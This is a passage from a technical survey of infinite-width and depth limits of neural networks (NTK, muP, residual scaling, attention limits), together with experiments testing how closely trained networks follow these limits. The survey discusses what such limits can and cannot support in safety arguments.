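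In general the loss L(t) must fall faster than 1/t², where t is training time. If it falls as 1/t^c, and the total of √L(t) over training grows no faster than the logarithm of the input dimension, then the squared gap between the two networks' outputs is at most a polynomial in that dimension times p^(−min(1, c/6)), where p is the number of neurons. Reducing this bound tenfold takes 100 times as many neurons when c = 3, and ten times as many when c is 6 or more. The theorem also covers errors from a finite training set and a finite step size.

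Glasgow and Bruna found that several synthetic problems met the condition when the target was smooth enough. But the theorem bounds a squared gap averaged over inputs, so it supports only average-case claims even where it applies.

### Deep networks and muP

In a deep network, each hidden layer has its own p × p weight matrix, and dividing the output by p doesn't determine how every layer should scale. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classified the possible scaling rules and proposed muP. The table restates their rules for plain stochastic gradient descent as the typical size of each layer's initial weights and the effective learning rate for those weights, omitting constants that don't depend on width.

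| Layer | Initial weights, kernel rule | Initial weights, muP | Learning rate, kernel rule | Learning rate, muP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | p |
| Hidden to hidden | 1/√p | 1/√p | 1/p | 1 |
| Output | 1/√p | 1/p | 1/p | 1/p |

The gradient that reaches a hidden unit scales with the output weights, so it is about 1/√p under the kernel rule and 1/p under muP. An update to a hidden layer changes the signal at the next layer by the learning rate times this gradient times p, the number of units summed over. Under muP that is 1 × (1/p) × p, which is of order one. Under the kernel rule it is (1/p) × (1/√p) × p, or 1/√p, which vanishes in the limit. Yang and Hu show that muP is, up to equivalent ways of writing it, the only stable rule in their class under which every layer's update has as large an effect as stability allows. With one hidden layer, muP is the mean-field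 rule.

They also prove that every stable rule in the class that lets the output change leads to either a feature-learning limit or a kernel limit, never both. This holds for tanh and a smooth version of ReLU. PyTorch's default settings lead to a kernel limit, because the learning rate has to shrink as 1/p to keep the output finite. Finite networks with these settings do learn features, so a developer who uses the defaults and keeps widening the network approaches a limit without the feature learning that the actual network has.

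In a feature-learning limit of the kind Yang and Hu study, the output starts at exactly zero and stays deterministic throughout training, so it doesn't depend on the random draw of initial weights, as it does in the kernel limit. This helps limit arguments, but Yang and Hu let the width go to infinity for a fixed number of training steps. Their theorem gives no convergence rate and doesn't cover training that lasts longer as networks get wider.

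*Barron Smoothness for Layers in Deep Neural Networks* (Welper, 2026) gives a rate for deep networks in a simpler problem, where finite layers are drawn at random from an infinite network that fits its target perfectly. With a well-chosen distribution, the expected extra loss is, to leading order, a sum over layers of a constant divided by the layer's width. The result does not establish whether gradient descent finds such a distribution.

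The limit can be computed by hand for a network with one hidden layer, no nonlinearity and a single number x as input. At infinite width, a neuron's incoming weight u and its outgoing weight v (multiplied by the width p) start as independent standard Gaussian variables. Training only produces linear combinations of these initial values, so the outgoing weight is always Av + Bu and the incoming weight is always Cv + Du, for some numbers A, B, C and D. The output is the average of the two weights' product, multiplied by the input, which is (AC + BD)x. Initially A = D = 1 and B = C = 0, so the output is zero. With half the squared error as the loss, one step at a learning rate of 0.5 on the example x = 1, y = 1 leaves A and D at 1 and raises B and C to 0.5. The output at x = 1 is then 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which fits the example exactly.

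Four numbers thus describe an infinitely wide linear network. Adding a nonlinearity removes this simplicity, because each step then applies nonlinear functions to the results of all earlier steps, and the formula for a neuron's weights grows longer each time. Yang and Hu's method, Tensor Programs, gives the rules for writing the formula, but evaluating it still requires numerical computation.

### Learnability at infinite and at polynomial width

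Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) show in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* that, for one idealised learner, an infinitely wide network's abilities do not depend on having infinitely many neurons. If they did, the infinitely wide network would be a poor guide to real ones.

The learner is Bayesian and doesn't follow a gradient. It multiplies the probability of each weight setting under random initialisation by exp(−pβ × training loss), then draws a network from the resulting distribution. The number β controls how strongly the data count. The exponent includes the width p because a random network under the mean-field rule outputs almost zero, and the probability that it approximates a less trivial target function shrinks exponentially with width, roughly as e^(−ps). Vaintrob and Hänni call s the reduced entropy, which measures how improbable the target is per neuron.

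The theorem concerns functions of d binary inputs and networks of fixed depth with bounded activations. "Polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of d, whereas the number of possible inputs is 2^d. For d = 100, d³ is a million and 2^d is about 10³⁰. The infinite-width learner can learn a family of targets from polynomially many examples if and only if a learner of some polynomial width can. Both are possible exactly when some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the targets with vanishing average error, which is equivalent to s being polynomial. Kernel limits do not meet this standard, because they need more than polynomially many examples to learn some parity functions that small networks can compute. A parity function indicates whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd.

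The proof goes from small to infinite networks by cloning neurons. It replaces each neuron of a small, accurate network with a large group of near-copies and rescales the weights, which leaves the output almost unchanged. If the small network has W neurons, only about W + d + 1 numbers per neuron of the wide network have to be near particular values, and the rest can remain random. The wide network is therefore not too improbable, which keeps s polynomial.

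In the other direction, the proof compresses an infinite network to a small one. The total variance of a layer's features is at most 1, so at most 100 directions can each carry 1% or more of it. Vaintrob and Hänni sample polynomially many neurons, preserve the neurons' behavior along the high-variance directions, and fill in the low-variance ones with fresh random noise. They show that this changes the output by at most a small δ on each of the 2^d inputs.

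A worst-case safety claim needs a bound like this one, which holds at every input, and such bounds are rare in this field. But this bound applies to a small network that Vaintrob and Hänni construct from the infinite one. For a small network trained separately, the guarantee covers only the average squared error. With labels of ±1, a completely wrong answer has a squared error of 4, so an average of 0.0004 still allows completely wrong answers on one input in 10,000, or about 10²⁶ inputs when d = 100.

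The theorem also has to make several idealisations:

- **Depth.** The exponents in the bounds grow with the number of layers. If the required width were d^(2L) for L layers (an invented but representative formula), then with d = 100 it would be 10⁸ for two layers and 10⁴⁰ for ten.
- **Learning algorithm.** Vaintrob and Hänni don't claim that practical training finds the Bayesian solution. In the online discussion *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, a reader asks whether a network could learn the parity of 1,000 bits, and the answer is yes for Bayesian learning and no for gradient descent. Practical training does succeed when the network must also output the parities of smaller groups of bits along the way.
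- **Data and activations.** The inputs are uniformly random bits, and ordinary ReLU is excluded because it is unbounded.

The restriction to Bayesian learning seems the most serious for safety, because the training algorithm helps determine which of many well-performing networks a developer gets. The theorem shows that the mean-field limit is a reasonable idealisation of what networks of feasible size can learn in principle, but not that any particular trained network is near the limit.

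### Attention layers

Transformers raise a further difficulty before training begins. In an attention layer, each token gets a score for every token in the text. In standard transformers, this score is the dot product of two vectors with n entries each, divided by √n. The layer turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average information from the tokens. With random weights, the dot product is a sum of n terms with random signs and has a typical size of √n, so after the division the score stays random however large n becomes.

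Earlier theories avoided this randomness in one of two ways. Some divide by n, which sends every score to zero, so each token attends equally to all the others and the layer no longer measures similarity. Others let the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the mechanism) go to infinity, which averages the randomness away, but real models have between 1 and 128 heads. *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi, 2025) derives the limit with the standard scaling and finitely many heads. The output is Gaussian for any given set of scores, but the scores are random, so the output's overall distribution is not Gaussian.

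Suppose one attention head averages two tokens whose values are independent with variance 1. Equal weights give an output with variance 0.5, and putting all the weight on one token gives variance 1. If each case occurred half the time, the average variance would be 0.75. A Gaussian with that variance exceeds 4 in absolute value about four times in a million, while the mixture does so about 32 times in a million. Someone who assumed a Gaussian would underestimate the chance of a value this extreme by a factor of eight.

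The scores are also common to all n coordinates of the output, so averaging over a wider layer doesn't remove their effect. Two infinitely wide attention layers with different random weights can therefore have different statistics, whereas in the usual picture averages over a layer converge to fixed values. Sakai and colleagues treat a single layer with random weights, and how that layer behaves during training remains to be worked out.

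### What a safety argument gains and loses

The main advantage of the feature-learning limit is that it could plausibly resemble the systems people worry about. Yang and Hu prove that in the kernel limit, a pretrained network does no better than a randomly initialised one when one later replaces its final layer and trains the network on a new task. Researchers can therefore learn little from the kernel limit about language models, whose usefulness depends on what they learn in pretraining. In the feature-learning limit, pretraining does change the representations, so researchers can at least state claims about what a network has learned to represent. How quickly real networks approach this limit as they widen is an experimental question.

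For general networks, the feature-learning limit has no prediction formula like the kernel limit's k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y. If an attacker changes one label, the features develop differently, and the only general way to find the effect is to recompute the whole course of training. A certificate would have to cover every change the attacker could make.

In the feature-learning limit, a network's outputs are also not enough to predict how further training will change it. In the kernel limit, they are enough if the kernel, the data and the learning rate are known. Yang and Hu describe two networks in the feature-learning limit that output zero for every input. One is freshly initialised, and earlier training at a very high learning rate has switched off every ReLU neuron in the other. A training step changes only the first. A safety argument based on this limit would therefore need to establish facts about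 the internal features of any model that will be fine-tuned later, even if the model's present output were known for every possible input.

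## Limits in depth, and in depth and width together

The theorems on wide networks hold the number of layers L fixed while the width p grows. But *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that many language models get deeper as they get wider, keeping their width at roughly 100 times their number of layers. Depth can cancel the benefit of width because every layer adds its own random fluctuations.

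### How fluctuations build up across layers

The effect already appears in a plain network without nonlinearities, where each layer multiplies the signal by a fresh random matrix. Suppose the weights are Gaussian with variance 1/p. A layer then multiplies the squared length of the signal by a random factor X, which is the average of p squared standard Gaussian numbers. X has mean 1 and variance 2/p. After L layers, the squared length relative to its starting value is

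Z = X₁ X₂ … X_L

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. In a wide layer, ln X has a mean of about −1/p and a variance of about 2/p. The layers are independent, so ln Z is approximately Gaussian with mean −L/p and variance 2L/p. Both depend on the ratio of depth to width, not on width alone.

With a width of 1,000 and 10 layers, the standard deviation of ln Z is 0.14, so most random networks preserve the squared length to within about 15%. With the same width and 1,000 layers, it is 1.4, so the typical network shrinks the squared length to 37% of its initial value, while about one in a hundred multiplies it by ten or more. The figures for 1,000 layers barely change when width and depth are both raised to a million.

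*Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (Hanin and Nica, 2018) proves that the same law holds for many other weight distributions. In ReLU networks, Z measures how strongly the output responds to a small change of the input in a given direction, and the variance is about 5L/p. If the layers differ in width, the sum of 1/width over all layers replaces L/p. One layer of 10 units contributes as much to this sum as 1,000 layers of 10,000 units.

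The two limits therefore do not commute, meaning that their order changes the result. If p goes to infinity first, every factor X equals 1 and the signal keeps its length at any depth. If L goes to infinity first, ln Z drifts down by about 1/p per layer and the signal shrinks to zero in almost every network, although the average of Z over all networks stays at 1. If both grow in proportion, Z remains random.

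Rare cases depart from the infinite-width limit sooner than typical ones. Hanin and Nica show that the average of Z^k grows roughly as e^(βk(k−1)/2), where β is the variance of ln Z. In the linear network with 10 layers of 1,000 units, β is 0.02. The average of Z² is 1.02, close to the infinite-width value of 1, but the average of Z²⁰ is above 40. The averages of high powers depend mostly on unusual draws of the initial weights, so a correction that looks negligible in a typical network can still be large in rare ones.

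The same compounding affects the NTK. *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Hanin and Nica, 2019) compares the average of K(x, x)² with the square of the average of K(x, x), for plain ReLU networks with random weights. The two would be equal if every network had the same kernel. For depth L and width p, their ratio grows as e^(5L/p), up to constant factors, so the kernel stays random when depth and width grow together.

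The kernel also moves during training. For one gradient step on a single example, and apart from constants and the learning rate, its expected relative change is of order

(L²/(p d)) e^(5L/p)

where d is the number of inputs. With L and d fixed, this vanishes as 1/p, in agreement with the kernel limit. If L, p and d all grow in proportion, it does not vanish, and a plain network can become ever wider without entering the kernel regime. Hanin and Nica add that plain ReLU networks only train stably when L/p is fairly small. They conjecture that large networks with a small but nonzero ratio learn features weakly.

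Roberts and Yaida reach a similar conclusion by a different method. In their series of finite-width corrections, the depth-to-width ratio L/p sets the relative size of successive terms. When the ratio is practically zero, the infinite-width limit describes the network well. At small nonzero ratios, the first correction accounts for most of the limit's error. When the ratio is far above 1, networks differ so much from one initialisation to the next that no simple description works.

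### The ratio in a language model

Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so L/p is about 0.008. The formula for plain ReLU networks would give ln Z a standard deviation of 0.2, so Z would typically vary by about 20% between random initialisations. By this measure, the model is near the infinite-width limit at initialisation, with a small but noticeable correction.

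The figure is only a rough guide for transformers, because they have residual connections. A plain layer replaces the signal with a random mixture of its parts, whereas a residual block adds its output to the signal, so that h becomes h + cF(h). If F is a random matrix like those above and c is small, each block multiplies the signal's squared length by a random factor with a variance of about 4c²/p. Over L blocks, these variances add up to about 4/p if c is 1/√L, and about 4/(pL) if c is 1/L. Neither total grows with depth, whereas the total in a plain network does.

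Most language models do not include such a factor c, but they normalise the signal before it enters each block. This keeps the size of the block's output steady while the running signal grows, so later blocks change the signal by smaller and smaller fractions. Roberts and Yaida find that residual connections allow a network of a given width to be deeper while remaining both trainable and open to their analysis.

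### Two limits for residual networks

Depth theories usually write the update in layer ℓ as

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + L^(−α) F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

with α between 1/2 and 1. Researchers mostly study the end points, where α = 1/2 gives the diffusive limit and α = 1 the smooth one.

Before training, the blocks are independent and their outputs point in random directions, so the sum of L outputs is about √L times the size of one. With α = 1/2, the total is of order one, and at infinite depth the many small random steps become a stochastic differential equation. With α = 1, the random total shrinks as 1/√L and vanishes in the limit. This leaves only the part common to successive blocks' outputs, and the signal follows an ordinary differential equation with depth as the time variable.

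The two rules also differ in how a block learns. For training to change the output by an order-one amount at any depth, each block's update must shift the signal by about 1/L. With α = 1, this shift is as large as the block's whole contribution. With α = 1/2, the block contributes about 1/√L, so training changes only about 1/√L of that contribution. A block that changes so little is nearly linear in its parameters, for the same reason that a network in the kernel regime is.

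Dey and colleagues analyze a block consisting of two weights multiplied together. The second-order part of an update is about L^(α−1) times the size of the first-order part. With α = 1/2, the ratio is a tenth at 100 layers and a hundredth at 10,000. With α = 1, the two parts stay comparable at any depth. Simulations of this toy model confirmed the scaling. So in the 1/√L limit, the running signal can still learn features even though each block trains lazily.

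To test whether this matters in practice, Dey and colleagues trained transformer language models of up to 1.9 billion parameters under both rules, and under muP without a depth factor. The table gives results for two model shapes with about the same number of parameters. Accuracy is averaged over tests of common sense, world knowledge and reading comprehension.

| Factor on each block | Loss, 32 layers of width 1,984 | Accuracy | Loss, 179 layers of width 832 | Accuracy |
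| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (muP only) | 2.302 | 54.3% | 2.386 | 52.0% |
| 1/√L | 2.326 | 54.3% | 2.417 | 50.1% |
| 1/L | 2.286 | 55.2% | 2.330 | 54.3% |

The 1/L rule did best in both shapes. Compared with muP alone, it saved 12% of the training computation at 32 layers and 34% at 179. It was also the only rule under which the best learning rate for a 2-layer model remained the best for models of up to 128 layers. An earlier analysis by Greg Yang and others had favoured 1/√L and argued that no value of α would let the best learning rate transfer across depths in this way.

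Simon and colleagues base their remark about qualitatively different solutions on these experiments, but their wording goes somewhat beyond the measurements, which cover loss, accuracy and the choice of learning rate. Tuning may also explain part of the gap, because Dey and colleagues tuned the learning rate on 2-layer models, and the best learning rate changes with depth under the 1/√L rule. Still, the theory suggests that the two limits differ, because blocks become linear in their parameters under only one of the two rules.

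### Commuting limits and the meaning of "close"

Soufiane Hayou and Greg Yang showed that the width and depth limits commute at initialisation for residual networks with the factor 1/√L. Training makes the question harder because each layer's update depends on signals that have passed through all the other layers, so the layers are no longer independent after the first step.

Zhang and Hayou (2026), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*, answer the question for networks without nonlinearities. They use the factor 1/√L, scale the width according to muP, and apply gradient clipping, a common technique that caps the size of each update. After any fixed number of steps, the output converges to the same deterministic value however p and L go to infinity. Over the random draw of initial weights, the root-mean-square gap between the network and the limit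 is at most

C (1/√p + 1/√L)

where C depends on the number of steps but not on width or depth. The dependence on width is the best possible, while simulations suggest that the true dependence on depth is milder.

Without clipping, the limits commute only in a weaker sense. After a single step, a large network's output is close to the limit with probability approaching 1, but the output's mean square goes to infinity as depth grows at any fixed width, because a few rare initialisations produce enormous outputs. For example, if 999 in 1,000 networks output 0 and one output 1,000, nearly all would be exactly at a limit of 0, but the mean square would be 1,000. A limit argument's premise that the network is close to its limit could therefore hold when stated as a probability and fail when stated as a mean square, for the same networks and limit.

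Zhang and Hayou report that other researchers have also proved commutation during training for the factor 1/L. So in the settings that the proofs cover, the order in which width and depth grow doesn't matter for either factor. The choice of factor still matters, because the two factors lead to different equations.

### Recurrent networks leave the limit sooner

A recurrent network applies the same weight matrix at every step of a sequence, so processing a long sequence is like passing through many layers. Seleznova (2026), in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, studies the simplest case, a linear recurrence with random weights, and finds that infinite-width predictions fail once the number of steps is comparable with √p, where p is the width. In a plain feedforward network, they fail only when the depth is comparable with p.

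Reuse of the matrix explains the difference. Independent layers amplify different random directions, and much of this averages out, while a matrix that acts repeatedly keeps strengthening the same few. For complex Gaussian weights, Seleznova derives the average squared size of the signal exactly:

Q = p/((t+1)(t+2)) × [∏(1 + j/p) − ∏(1 − j/p)]

Both products run from j = 0 to t + 1. The first is roughly e^(t²/(2p)), so Q moves away from its infinite-width value of 1 when t² is comparable to p. At a width of 10,000, the formula gives a Q of 1.04 after 100 steps, 1.8 after 200, 9.9 after 300 and 177 after 400. In a feedforward network of the same width with independent linear layers, the average is still 1 after 400 layers, and the variance of ln Z is only 0.08.

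The signal is at least as large with real-valued weights as with complex ones, and it grew even faster in simulations of recurrences with ReLU units. Infinite-width theory gives the same signal size for recurrent and feedforward networks, so it cannot predict this failure.

Linear recurrences are building blocks of state-space models, an alternative to transformers for long texts. Processing a text of 2,000 tokens takes 2,000 steps, so by Seleznova's criterion the width would have to be well above 4 million for the infinite-width prediction to hold. The analysis covers Gaussian weights before training, but many state-space models start from other weights, and how training affects the result is an open problem.

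### Bounds that hold for every input

For transformers, the result that comes nearest to what a worst-case argument needs is in Gibson and Reisinger (2026), *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers*. AdamW is the standard training algorithm for large language models. Gibson and Reisinger use the 1/L rule, average over H attention heads in each layer, and let both L and H grow. The gap between the finite transformer and its limit is then at most of order

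1/L + 1/(L^(1/3) √H)

This bound covers the largest gap over all inputs whose token vectors lie within a fixed distance of the origin, including inputs that never occurred in training. Surprisingly, it does not get looser as the text gets longer, although the standard way to extend a bound from single inputs to a whole set gives looser bounds as the inputs gain dimensions. However, the bound controls only the mean-square gap over the random initial weights, not the largest gap over them.

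The proof relies partly on AdamW's weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. Attention multiplies several weight matrices together, so its gradients can grow as the cube of the weights, and directly extending earlier arguments would give bounds that grow triply exponentially with the number of training steps. Gibson and Reisinger show that weight decay keeps the weights within a fixed region throughout training.

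For 126 layers and 128 heads, the two terms of the bound are about 0.008 and 0.018, before multiplying by a constant that the rate leaves out. That constant could be large, because the proof uses exponential bounds on the size of the hidden signal. The model has only attention layers, with no normalisation and no causal mask, which stops a text-generating model from using later tokens. The uniform bound is therefore more relevant to image models and to language models that fill in missing words than to chatbots.

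No such bound exists yet for transformers that use the factor 1/√L. Gradients travel from the last layer back to the first, so the gradient at each layer depends on the random weights of later layers. The usual theory of stochastic differential equations requires a solution to depend only on randomness that has already occurred. Gibson and Reisinger leave open how to satisfy this requirement.

In *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers*, Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues (2026) study training directly in the 1/L limit with infinitely many heads. They prove that gradient flow reaches a global minimum if the initial loss is small enough and a condition on the NTK holds at the start. The theorem does not cover training from a high loss, which is where language models normally begin.

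### Which infinite transformer?

A transformer has more than one infinite limit. Width, depth and the number of heads can each go to infinity, alone or in a fixed proportion, and the factor multiplying each block's output determines which equation results. A finished network does not determine its limit, because the same factor can fit different scaling rules. For example, if a transformer has L = 100 layers and multiplies each block's output by 0.1, that factor equals both 1/√L and 10/L. As L grows, the network approaches a diffusion under the first rule and a smooth path under the second.

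A limit argument about this network therefore has to specify which family it uses. Even if someone proved that the smooth limit never produces a forbidden output, the diffusive limit might still produce one, and the actual network could be closer to the diffusive limit.

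## Experiments that compare trained networks with the kernel limit

Experimenters can check whether a trained network is near the kernel limit. Some measure how much the NTK changes during training, since it would stay fixed in the limit. Others train a network and its kernel predictor on the same data and compare their outputs or accuracy. Still others look for behaviours that the limit predicts, such as reliable estimates of uncertainty. Most of the direct comparisons date from 2019 to 2023 and use image classifiers that are small by today's standards. Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly refined their conclusions.

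### How far the kernel moves

Let K_0 and K_T be the matrices of kernel values before and after training. The simplest measure of how much the kernel changed is the relative change ‖K_T − K_0‖/‖K_0‖, where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This measure can mislead because it also counts changes in overall scale. If training doubles every kernel value, the relative change is 1, but the network still learns the same patterns in the same order, only faster, and the doubling cancels out of the prediction formula k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y. Researchers therefore also use measures that ignore scale, such as the correlation between the entries of the two matrices.

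In *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues got results that depended heavily on how they measured change in the kernel. They computed the kernel on 25 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and used the initialisation common in practice. They tested two fully connected networks, a simple convolutional network (which applies the same small filters at every position of an image) and a WideResNet, a residual convolutional network with adjustable width. In the convolutional networks, the relative change was large and grew with width, the opposite of what the theory predicts, but nearly all of it was rescaling. Measured by correlation, the kernel of the simple convolutional network hardly changed when the network was wide, and the fully connected networks also moved towards the limit over most of the widths tested.

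In the WideResNet, a much stronger architecture, the correlation between the kernels before and after training fell as the network widened, instead of rising as predicted. Goldblum and colleagues traced this to the combination of skip connections and batch normalisation, which rescales signals using the statistics of each training batch. Without either one, the correlation stayed roughly constant as width grew, but still did not rise.

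Depth and the size of the initial weights also affect how closely a network follows the kernel limit. In a deep network with small initial weights, gradients shrink as they travel back through the layers (the ordered phase), and with large ones they grow (the chaotic phase). Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020), in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, trained fully connected networks of width 256 on 128 images of handwritten digits. In the chaotic phase the kernel changed a lot during training, especially in deeper networks. In the ordered phase it changed little at any depth, as the theory predicts, but most ordered networks with 20 layers never reached a low training loss.

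A November 2026 follow-up suggests that the theory may be less reliable even in the ordered phase. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, trained convolutional networks with 2 to 32 layers and 16 to 256 channels (the convolutional counterpart of width) to tell aeroplanes from frogs. They measured the kernel's rotation, which is zero if training only rescales the kernel. Rotation generally grew with the ratio of depth to width in all phases. In ordered networks with 256 channels, extra layers raised it about tenfold, while the kernel's variation between random initialisations stayed small. So a kernel that is nearly deterministic at the start can still rotate substantially during training. For networks that were shallow relative to their width, the rotation was small and the relative change was about 1, which fits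 the rescaling that Goldblum and colleagues saw. The evidence comes from one two-class task with three training runs per configuration.

### A kernel that settles late

Several studies find that the kernel changes early in training and then stabilises. In *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026), the kernel of a vision transformer, computed on ten training points, barely changed after the first 50 to 200 epochs (passes through the training data) of an 800-epoch run. *The proton structure one mode at a time* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a network that physicists fitted to scattering data. New eigenvalues of the kernel became important early in training, and then the leading ones stayed roughly constant.

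Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found no such slowdown. Their convolutional network behaved like its initial kernel for only about 140 batches, or half an epoch. After that, they repeatedly extracted the network's current kernel and fitted it to the full training set. The test error of these kernels fell steadily on a logarithmic scale for the rest of the 32 epochs. The disagreement comes partly from how the results are plotted, because steady progress on a logarithmic scale looks like an early burst on a linear one.

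A kernel that stabilizes only late in training would not be enough to support an argument from the infinite-width limit. The infinite-width kernel depends on the architecture and the inputs, so an analyst can compute it before training, whereas a kernel that settles after 50 epochs has already adapted to the labels. The later kernel can still summarize the trained network very well. Kelly, Malamud and Xu (2025) report that the NTK of a trained network often matches or beats the accuracy of the network itself. But an analyst has to train the network to obtain this kernel, and an attacker who alters the training labels also alters the kernel.

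Other recent work finds that representations change during training in cases where a fixed kernel would have been a convenient explanation of the network's behavior. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports such changes during grokking, the long delay between when some networks fit their training data and when they start to do well on new data. One hypothesis had been that these networks behave as fixed-kernel predictors until the delay ends. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the parameters and hidden states of language models are both far from their initial values after 5,000 steps of pretraining.

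### Accuracy of networks and kernel predictors

Kernel movement would matter less if the network and the kernel predictor still made the same predictions. Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020) tested this in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network* by comparing two classic convolutional networks, LeNet and AlexNet, with their linearised versions, which keep only the first-order term in the parameters. At standard width, LeNet has about 60,000 parameters and AlexNet about 60 million. The tasks were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ten kinds of snake from ImageNet.

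| Network and width | Task | Test accuracy, network | Test accuracy, linearised | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet, standard | MNIST | 99.2% | 93.2% | 6.0 |
| LeNet, 60 times wider | MNIST | 99.4% | 98.9% | 0.5 |
| LeNet, standard | CIFAR-10 | 62.5% | 42.3% | 20.2 |
| LeNet, 60 times wider | CIFAR-10 | 78.8% | 65.6% | 13.2 |
| AlexNet, standard | Snakes | 53.8% | 35.2% | 18.6 |
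| AlexNet, 4 times wider | Snakes | 57.0% | 39.2% | 17.8 |

The gap shrinks with width, as the theory predicts, and nearly closes on MNIST. On harder images it remains large even at the greatest width that fitted in memory. The small improvement for AlexNet may be noise, since 0.8 points correspond to four of the 500 test images. Samarin and colleagues also tracked outputs on individual images and found that, at standard width, the outputs of LeNet and its linearised version separated almost as soon as training began, even on MNIST.

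These numbers may exaggerate the failure of the theory. The linearised models fitted their training data badly, with 42.9% training accuracy for standard LeNet on CIFAR-10, so part of the gap reflects poor optimisation. Samarin and colleagues also used practical learning rates, while the theorems assume very small ones. They cite an earlier result in which an infinite-width kernel from Arora and colleagues reached 77.1% on CIFAR-10, against 83.3% for the finite network. Lee and colleagues reported close agreement for a WideResNet, but that network had reached somewhat less than 80% training accuracy, and a gap in test accuracy seemed to be opening near the end of training.

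Vyas and colleagues designed their experiments to remove several of these doubts. They used the kernel parameterisation, so that their networks would provably reach the kernel limit if widened enough, and they trained the network, the infinite-width kernel and the finite network's initial kernel with the same optimiser. They then measured how fast test error falls with the number n of training images. On pictures of dogs and horses, the error fell as n^(−0.307) for the network, n^(−0.213) for the infinite-width kernel and n^(−0.185) for the initial kernel. At these rates, a thousand times more data would cut the network's error to about an eighth and the infinite-width kernel's to less than a quarter. Even if the two start with equal accuracy, the ratio of the kernel's error to the network's therefore grows as data accumulate.

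Within the practical range, width barely changed the exponent, which was 0.276 for a network with 16 channels and 0.279 for one with 1,024. A learning rate ten times lower still gave 0.262. With the number of training images fixed at 4,000, widening the network first improved it and then made it slightly worse, as its error moved towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The decline was clearer on a second task with 1,000 training images, where widths of up to 4,096 were feasible. This is good evidence that the kernel limit is real and that useful networks are far from it. Vyas and colleagues point out that the equivalence holds when the width far exceeds the number of training examples, whereas practical networks usually have far more examples than units per layer.

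### Weak optimisers as an explanation

Sernau (2024) argues in *Infinite Width Models That Work* that the usual explanation for the accuracy gap, that kernel models don't learn features, doesn't fully explain it. An infinitely wide layer with random weights already contains every feature its units could have learned, so the final layer only has to give more weight to the useful ones. Sernau proves that this reweighting can reproduce any change in the features, and attributes the gap at least partly to the optimiser. Standard NTK models correspond to training with plain gradient descent, while practitioners train with Adam, which adds momentum and adapts its step sizes.

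Sernau trained a six-layer transformer on C4, a large collection of web text, with different models in place of its feedforward blocks. The standard NTK did worse than an ordinary block whose first layer was frozen at random values. Neither learns features, so something else must explain the difference. An NTK that imitates an optimizer closely related to Adam matched the frozen block across a wide range of widths.

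This establishes that a weak optimiser accounts for part of the gap, but not that an NTK can match a fully trained block. Sernau's theory suggests that the two should converge at infinite width, but Sernau leaves the experimental test to future work. A weak optimiser can't explain the results of Vyas and colleagues, who used the same optimiser for the network and the kernels. The theorem describes what an infinite set of features can express, and doesn't bound how many random features a finite model needs or how much data it takes to pick out the right ones.

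### Useful predictions without close outputs

The infinite-width kernel can be useful for predicting how training will go even when it approximates the trained network poorly. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Infinite-Width NTKs for Characterizing and Improving Model Training* (DeOliveira, Gerych and Rundensteiner, AAAI 2025) uses the kernel to choose architectures without training any of them. The method measures how well the classes are separated by the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, which the network would learn last. On CIFAR-10, it picked the architecture that later performed best. Its full ranking had an overlap score of 0.829 with the ranking from actual training, where 1 is perfect agreement.

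The kernel also helped to find wrong labels. The researchers randomly corrupted 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, then checked the 20% of images that the kernel ranked as most suspicious. This uncovered 54% of the corrupted labels with a two-layer kernel and 60% with a deeper convolutional one, compared with 20% for a random check. Computing the deeper kernel took about two and a half minutes, while training the corresponding wide finite network for 100 epochs took almost 15 hours.

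The kernel can help in choosing an architecture if it ranks the candidates in roughly the right order, but a safety claim about outputs or rare inputs needs more than that. Two models with nearly equal accuracy can still disagree on individual inputs. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, the widest LeNet made about 60 errors and its linearised version about 110, a difference in accuracy of only half a percentage point. If these errors fell on different images, the two models would disagree on about 170 images.

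They could disagree far more on inputs that the test set doesn't contain. Suppose a classifier outputs +1 for "stop sign" and −1 for anything else, and someone puts a small sticker on a sign. Let the infinite-width kernel assign the value 1 to each picture with itself and 0.99 to the pair with and without the sticker. Any predictor f built from this kernel satisfies

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ √(2 − 2K(x, x′))

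where ‖f‖ measures how sharply the predictor can vary. If ‖f‖ is 5, the sticker changes the output by at most 0.71, too little to turn +1 into a negative number. But a trained network may have learned a feature that responds to stickers, so that its own kernel value for the pair is only 0.5. The same formula then allows a change of 5. If no test image has a sticker, both models can score equally well, and the robustness that an analyst proves for the kernel predictor would be absent from the network.

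### Optimisation and forgetting

*On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) tested predictions of the kernel limit. One is that natural gradient descent, an optimiser that takes the curvature of the problem into account, is guaranteed to converge fast if the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel is positive and the network's derivatives stay nearly constant within a certain distance of the starting weights.

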